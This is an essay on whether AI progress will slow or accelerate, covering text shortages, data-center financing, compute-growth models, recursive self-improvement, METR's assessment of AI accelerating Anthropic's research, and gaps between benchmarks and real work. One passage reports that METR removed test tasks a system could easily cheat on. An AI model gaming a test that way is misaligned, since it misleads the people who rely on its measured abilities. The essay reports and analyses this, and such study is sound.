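Language models are first trained on text written by people, and the supply of that text grows far more slowly than developers scale up training. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. To get the lowest error from a given amount of compute, developers usually increase model size and the amount of text each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed grows 2.2-fold a year, so finding ten times more text would postpone the shortage by only 2.9 years.

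The first year of that window is almost over, and METR's horizons show no sign of slowing. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems and developers need little new text. Genewein and colleagues think that such self-generated experience, from simulations and the real world, may overcome the shortage of text "relatively smoothly". However, the model must generate every attempt, which increases the need for compute.

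METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* said that training models to act as agents might be a one-time boost from easy gains. The paper still considered this training more likely to speed up the trend than to leave it unchanged, and the shorter doubling times since then suggest that this was right.

Developers can also train a model on text written by an earlier one. Kebande (2026) warns in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, a position paper with no measurements of its own, that this may degrade models over successive generations and amplify their biases. The danger seems smallest where a computer can filter out mistakes. A computer can check code by running tests, but nobody has an automatic test for a sound legal argument or a good short story. A shortage of text could therefore be slowing progress in the areas that METR's chart doesn't cover.

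### The Stanford panel

The most pessimistic recent assessment of scaling comes from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts for a report every five years. The 2026 report, by a 12-member panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, came out on November 10. According to Constantin, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that new, high-quality data is now running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

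The panel describes a real shortage of data, though developers have a partial substitute. Its claim about cost is harder to accept as it stands, because the companies are still paying. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Giving models more time to reason does not avoid the problem either, because a model that thinks for longer uses more compute on every question, and those costs grow with the number of users. Smarter algorithms would help if they arrive fast enough to offset the scarcity.

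The panel also wrote that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". The report's strongest point may be that AI "is not yet paying its way" financially.

### Who pays

Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require the industry's spending on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure, or capex) to more than double annually. Capex will be around $1 trillion in 2027. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7–8% of current world output. It would pass a tenth of world output a few months later.

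Actual spending has grown fast, though not that fast. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald puts their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. The forecasts for later years diverge:

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year |
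| TrendForce, nine companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | none given |

The consensus comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*; a hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce includes four Chinese companies in its count. Spending does not double in 2027 in either forecast, and in the consensus it levels off straight afterwards, as sceptics have been expecting. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

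However, the builders' finances give good reason to expect some levelling off. The five largest American builders have so far paid mostly with cash from their own businesses, but between 2023 and early 2026 their spending grew about 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already passed its cash flow and Amazon's was about to, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. On the same trends, the ratio of spending to cash flow grows by 38% a year, so about two years after the overall crossover the five would be spending twice their operating cash flow.

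The five companies can borrow the difference or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon has sold bonds. All five are profitable, but unlike spending from their own cash flow, raising money this way depends on outside investors, who can change their minds.

Anthropic is an example of how the younger companies finance their expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's growth, much of which lenders committed before its revenue rose rapidly. The largest piece is $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments go to the lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75%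 interest on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom and its partners want to expand their scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. That would cost about $760 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Revenue has grown enough to make such plans conceivable. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of over $40 billion. The Information presents the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, and puts the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion.

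The guarantees are a weak point in Epoch AI's case. Broadcom and Google earn money from the same boom as the companies they are guaranteeing, so a slump that left Anthropic unable to pay would probably hurt them too. The article also appeared in August, before AI shares fell sharply in the autumn and Anthropic completed a record initial public offering. This looks more like investors becoming more selective than a halt in funding, but it is too recent to show up in chip orders.

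According to S&P Global (2026), such a boom usually ends when the return on the next investment drops below the cost of financing it, and a period of lower investment follows. At 8.5% interest, that return already has to be fairly high, and the Stanford panel found no sign of AI's benefits in companies' returns.

Even then, compute would keep growing for a while. Lenders are paying out the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, with some $24 billion due by the summer of 2027, and the largest data centers take up to two years to build. Suppose spending stays flat, each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and nobody retires old chips. If the world's stock of computing power had been growing 2.6-fold a year, it would then grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. After three years it would be four times its starting size, compared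 with almost 18 times under the old trend.

### What a slowdown would do to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues have worked out what slower growth in compute would mean for METR's measure. They treat the time horizon Y as a function of training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute, and get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then after a short adjustment

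growth of Y = s · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm, s is the slope of 0.45 from the Llama and Qwen models, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The terms in front of the growth of compute are constants. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

They then applied this to OpenAI's plans, as reported in the press in 2025, in which compute grows at its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. This delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, it comes seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Delays also grow if the returns to compute diminish, as they may be doing given the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen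 results. A one-week horizon would then come seven years late instead of two.

GPT-6 Astra has since reached the one-week horizon. A working month is two doublings longer, which would take about nine months at a doubling time of 131 days. If that pace holds, AI will pass both milestones before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins, so a later plateau in compute would not protect anyone from what AI can do by then.

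For the argument about institutions, the useful quantity is growth during a lag. In OpenAI's figures for 2018 to 2025, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so as a rough rule the horizon multiplies each year by about the same factor as compute:

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth over a lag of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 6 months | 48 times |
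| 2.5 times (recent chip sales) | 9 months | 16 times |
| 1.8 times (first year of flat spending) | 14 months | 6 times |
| 1.5 times (third year of flat spending) | 20 months | 3.4 times |
| 1.3 times (better chips alone) | 32 months | 2.2 times |

Under this rule, flat spending would make the problem manageable within a few years. A legislature that takes three years to act would face systems with horizons three or four times longer than when it began, instead of 48 times longer.

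The rule may be too reassuring, because the horizon has recently grown faster than compute. The horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is sevenfold growth a year, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. If that relation holds, compute growth of 2.5-fold a year would still lengthen the horizon 3.6-fold a year. That was its average pace from 2019 to 2025, so the chip shortage would undo only the recent acceleration.

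In 2025, METR expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth only "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. Whitfill and colleagues allow for this offset only to the extent that researchers contribute alongside experiments. When they add a growing number of human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. They state that their forecasts assume AI systems can't replace those researchers in large enough numbers to get around the shortage of chips.

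## Better methods and AI that speeds up AI research

A shortage of chips slows AI down less if developers get more out of each chip. They do this through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. The improvements include new network designs, better training data and better software around the finished model. Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency and call the product effective compute. If developers use four times as much compute, and their new methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold.

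Suppose growth in compute slows while methods keep improving at their old rate. Effective compute then grows as follows each year, with the pace on a logarithmic scale compared with the top row:

| Yearly growth in compute | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 times | 24 times |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 times (81% of the old pace) | 15 times (85%) |
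| 1.5 times | 4.5 times (61%) | 9 times (69%) |
| No growth | 3 times (44%) | 6 times (56%) |

Even if compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow at about half its previous pace. Whitfill and colleagues predict a much sharper slowdown because they assume that methods improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The research group Forethought collected such measurements in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The halving time was 16 months for image recognition and 4 months for the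 board game Go. Across computing as a whole, nearly half the classes of algorithm hardly improved in decades, so steady progress isn't guaranteed.

More recent estimates are higher. Genewein and colleagues cite about sixfold a year for modern AI models, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues. They also cite Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. That figure includes cheaper hardware and price competition, and it covers running models, not training them. It also measures how quickly an existing capability becomes cheaper rather than how quickly the best models improve. The falling price still matters for institutions. If a dangerous task costs $1 million in AI fees when a model first manages it, three years of 13-fold annual falls would cut the cost to about $450. A law aimed at the few companies that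 can afford the first version might by then have to cover almost everyone.

Whether compute or methods have contributed more depends on the period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that compute had contributed more up to then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Both can be true, because faster improvement in methods can make them the larger contributor. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, compute accounts for 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, but if methods improve sixfold, they account for 56%.

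Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers have to test their ideas. His statement therefore doesn't mean that AI companies could do without more chips. Some methods may also help only in very large models, so nobody would discover them without larger training runs. For these reasons, the lower rows of the table probably overstate progress, unless developers find another way to speed up research, most obviously by using AI.

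### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A simple model of it starts with ordinary research. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. The yearly growth rate of S is

growth rate = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

where λ is the return to added effort, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves, and k is a constant. As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring and budgets. If AI systems do all of it, R depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with S gives

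growth rate = k · S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and growth accelerates. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows but never reaches a ceiling. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of six months, software quality multiplies as follows:

| λ − β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
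|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 4.5 | 38 | 1,800 | infinite before the end of year 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 10 | 24 | 95 |

By the time the model reaches infinity, it has stopped describing anything real. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in any finite system slow the growth long before then, making the curve S-shaped. They add that nobody knows where those frictions would begin. The first column matters more for anyone hoping to watch the data and react, because after a year the three cases differ by about 20%, less than the error in most measurements of capability. Two years later, the accelerating case is 75 times ahead of the slowing one.

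Past research gives a way to estimate λ/β. If software improved at a steady rate, the growing effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, which means that

λ/β = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

with both growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought made this comparison, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. The ratio would then be above 1, and full automation of AI research would set off accelerating progress, even on a fixed stock of chips.

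The result depends heavily on the choice of proxy. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year and the compute they use for experiments quadruples. If only researchers count, the loop accelerates as long as software improves more than twofold a year. Forethought's central estimate, a doubling every six months or fourfold a year, is well above that. If researchers and experiments matter equally, effort grows about 2.8-fold a year. The threshold for λ/β is also higher, because with a fixed stock of chips, better AI can multiply the researchers but not the compute. Doubling S then raises effort by only a factor of √2, so λ/β has to exceed 2. That requires software to improve more than eightfold a year, so neither fourfold nor sixfold improvement is enough.

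Forethought's partial answer is that these rates mostly measure efficiency, and that new capabilities may be an even larger part of software progress. A more capable AI researcher might also choose better experiments, which would ease the shortage of compute. But both points make S harder to measure, so we can't conclude from this estimate that the loop would accelerate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

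From August to October 2026, a METR team at Anthropic studied whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

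The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

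METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. The AI systems were not doing the most important parts of model training on their own, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that they might do so soon.

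Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of its team had received a job offer from the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Readers have to rely largely on METR's judgment that AI is the cause, though none of this makes that conclusion wrong.

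The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in September. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

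### Why a doubling needs so much more research

A doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to the researchers, as Cotra (2026) works out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on both compute and methods, and compute did not speed up. To double the overall rate of progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast if they had provided half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they had provided two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress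 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that using the company's internal models speeds them up about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10. This supports Cotra's figure less than it appears to, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and because the figure depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour counted for 70% of research and experiments for 30%, tripling the pace at which methods improve would take less than five times the labour.

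In Cotra's last step, a single increase in labour, even a tenfold one, raises the growth rate only for a while, because faster progress also makes ideas harder to find more quickly. The boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. A year at double speed is therefore compatible with all three cases of the feedback model.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's numbers in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The best ECI scores began to rise roughly twice as fast in 2024, a change that Epoch AI traced to reasoning models and that came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also about doubled. Because each company's pace doubled only once, the industry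 as a whole did not speed up fourfold.

This fits well with the lower figure of 1.4 that METR got when it included every developer. It also partly agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI contributed to the fast progress in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

Another outside reader, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of AECI scores in several ways. The data fit a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as before. The post also notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes named hiring as a leading cause. It still concludes that progress may now be about twice as fast as before, but that 1.5 times is more likely for much of 2026.

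A speed-up of 1.5 would still matter a great deal to a slow institution, because the growth factor over the institution's lag is raised to the power of the speed-up. If the time horizon would have grown 48-fold over a three-year lag, it would grow about 330-fold with a speed-up of 1.5 and about 2,300-fold with a speed-up of 2.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published another sign of acceleration, the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code and reported it as log-perplexity, where lower is better.

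*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and a METR colleague, November 24, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten. Under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall more and more slowly, so the sudden steepening needs another explanation.

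AI assistance is one possible explanation for the steep line. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes another that doesn't require it. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used the extra compute it had built up in the meantime. The line would flatten once OpenAI had caught up.

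Anthropic's data give this some support. When Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

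Two measures of what models can do, the ECI and METR's capability index, also show no break at the time when OpenAI's loss started falling faster. On December 5, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in an unfinished research note, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises in Swedish. They suggest that models differ in a second skill, how well they use a longer written answer to work through a problem. In their account, progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two skills has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

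Kaplan notes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but barely changed loss. Loss therefore misses much of what makes current models capable, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean sevenfold faster progress. The OpenAI data support the claim that pretraining still had plenty of room for improvement in 2026 more strongly than the claim that AI has started to improve itself.

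### Can AI choose the right experiments?

An AI system that writes code quickly can still waste compute on badly chosen experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the choice of experiments separately from coding. They gave models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. The researchers then compared how much experimental compute each model needed to reach the same score as a human expert. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

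Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models at that time were about a third as efficient as the experts. Final scores showed no comparable break in trend, so the models were mostly reaching good results with less compute.

This result matters for the feedback loop because better judgment reduces the compute that experiments need. A researcher who needs half as much compute for the same result can do as much as one who has twice the compute. If the three-month doubling continued, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year, far faster than anyone can build data centers. But the sample is only eight problems, and the trend rests on less than a year of data. The researchers also set the problems, while in a company someone has to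 decide which problems are worth solving.

Current systems do less well at deciding what research to do. *rTaste* (2026) tested whether AI agents could read a recent paper, propose five small experiments, predict their results and choose the best one. The agents were better at proposing experiments than at judging their own proposals, and a team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. Earlier in 2026, METR had found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or allocate budgets. People may still make those decisions because they are better at them or because they want to stay in charge, and how soon that might change depends on the reason.

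### The case against an intelligence explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is too weak to cause runaway progress. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates from the available data that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

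The number is easier to interpret as a feedback gain. If each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to another, and so on, the total is 1/(1 − gain) times the original improvement, or between 1.11 and 1.25 times. AI would make research permanently faster by 11% to 25%, and people and chips would still supply the rest. The loop sustains itself only if the gain reaches 1, at which point the total is no longer finite.

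Naam's reasons match the two ways the feedback model can fail. Progress requires exponentially more resources, including compute for experiments, so extra AI researchers would have too few chips to test their ideas on. Ideas also become harder to find, which β represents. He suggests that we may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. That would fit a future in which chip supplies grow more slowly, AI assistance roughly makes up the difference, and capability growth remains an ordinary exponential.

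Naam also argued that the data showed no signs of acceleration. The strongest evidence against that point is METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later. If AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Sustaining that pace permanently would require a gain of about 0.4, which is at least twice what Naam's figure implies but still well below 1. If the speed-up is temporary, the gain could be lower. So even if METR's result is right and Naam's estimate is too low, an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow.

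Davidson (2026), of Forethought, reaches a similar middle position in *Updates from METR report* by dividing the loop into three stages. He was not replying to Naam, but his analysis is directly relevant to the limits Naam describes.

In the first stage, better models provide more research labour. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the ECI produced a very large increase in labour. In the second stage, more labour has to produce more research despite a limited supply of chips. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. But it doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several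 times today's pace. In the third stage, research has to improve the models, which also seems somewhat easier than he had thought.

Davidson concludes that accelerating progress is now more likely but that "It could still go either way." He adds that fully automated research would make progress much faster even if the loop did not accelerate. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. This partly answers Naam, but METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

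Training time also limits how quickly one AI model can help build the next, since each can take months to train. Forethought replies that better algorithms have made training runs more efficient and could keep shortening them. Developers could also accept lower quality in exchange for shorter runs, though they would lose some of the benefit of scale.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so fast that it will soon be superhuman in most respects either way. The argument about institutional lag partly supports him, since it depends on only another year or two of ordinary exponential growth, which even a slowing loop could provide. An accelerating loop would mainly reduce how much warning people get, because recent growth would no longer be a guide to the next year.

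### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research that year. On November 10, the group used METR's assessment to revise its dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

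They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extending the growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
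| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods behind these dates share much of their evidence, so the agreement between the dates is less impressive than it seems. Most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic has published about itself, and the forecasters name METR's report as their biggest influence. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up, several of the dates would move later.

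The full model also failed a recent test. In August, even the version with the most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure therefore means relying on a small, unrepresentative share of them. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary and say they published quickly because they considered it urgent.

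Their earlier forecasts have moved by years within months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Part of the change came from new data, but Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon such a system would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. By August, the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In that update Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

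The November dates are therefore best treated as projections that depend on METR's main estimate being right and the present acceleration continuing. Even the latest date in the table is less than two years away, so if any of the dates is right, a legislature that starts now and takes three years to act will be too late.

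## From benchmark growth to effects in the world

All these dates concern what AI can do inside a few research companies. The argument about institutions concerns consequences, such as lost jobs, hacked computer systems or a weapon in the wrong hands, which need not grow as fast as test scores. METR's time horizon, which has been doubling about every four months, measures only clean tasks, with full instructions and automatic marking. An AI system that does well on these still has to succeed at real work, where the instructions are vague and somebody has to be satisfied with the result, and then people have to adopt it.

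### Benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

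Naam gets the benchmark horizons by converting ECI scores to METR-style horizons. The figures of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning that they use the converted score for the kind of model the staff were using. He also compares the internal horizons with that of the best model available on September 1, whose converted 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

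Google's data come from the model card (a technical summary) of Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI explained its method in September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier goes through researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether the agent succeeded, leaving out sessions with an unclear outcome. OpenAI then groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It published newer figures on November 18 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. They are enough for a rough check on Naam's 12 minutes. The last two rows of this table come from putting the success rates into METR's curve, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint:

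| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without human help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without human help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure. Both are imprecise, because 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in the data, and rounding in the percentages alone could put the result anywhere from 12 to 20 minutes.

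Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The table is consistent with this, since the change from 13 to 16 minutes is within the rounding error. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than the benchmark trend. On these figures, agents are improving at long tasks about as fast as in METR's chart, from a much lower starting point, while the tasks people can safely leave to them have hardly become longer.

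The 33-fold gap in task length looks smaller when measured in success rates or calendar time. If the matched models have a benchmark horizon of 33 times 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts that they will succeed at 87% of tasks that take two to four hours. OpenAI measured 46%, about half the predicted rate. A 33-fold gap is also about five doublings, so at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by 22 months if the ratio stayed constant, and by more if it keeps growing, as Naam believes.

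OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't measure capability alone. If people hand over harder problems as agents improve, success rates will understate progress. Human help is also common. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate by more than half. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). This is probably too harsh, because OpenAI's 25% success rate for these tasks counts only those completed without human intervention. The equivalent rate for watching a training run for problems is 79%.

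### Three objections to the comparison

Naam's essay replies to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong index. Because the horizon is roughly an exponential function of the ECI score, a modest error in the score makes the estimate in hours wrong by a large factor, and METR has too few long tasks to check the conversion at 26.7 hours. But a comparison without the ECI still shows a large gap. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week, some 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

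Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That can't explain the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each company's work with benchmark results for matching models, but it could explain part of the 133. Anthropic might also get much better results from real work, but it has not published comparable data, and it redacted much of METR's evidence. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

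The objection about impossible tasks is harder to dismiss. When METR updated its test suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a system could easily cheat. Nobody screens researchers' everyday requests this way, and some may have no solution. If 30% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 66% and 50% of the remaining ones in October, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 77 minutes. That would reduce Naam's headline 33-fold gap to about sevenfold, but benchmarks would still be a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised.

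### Work that takes judgment

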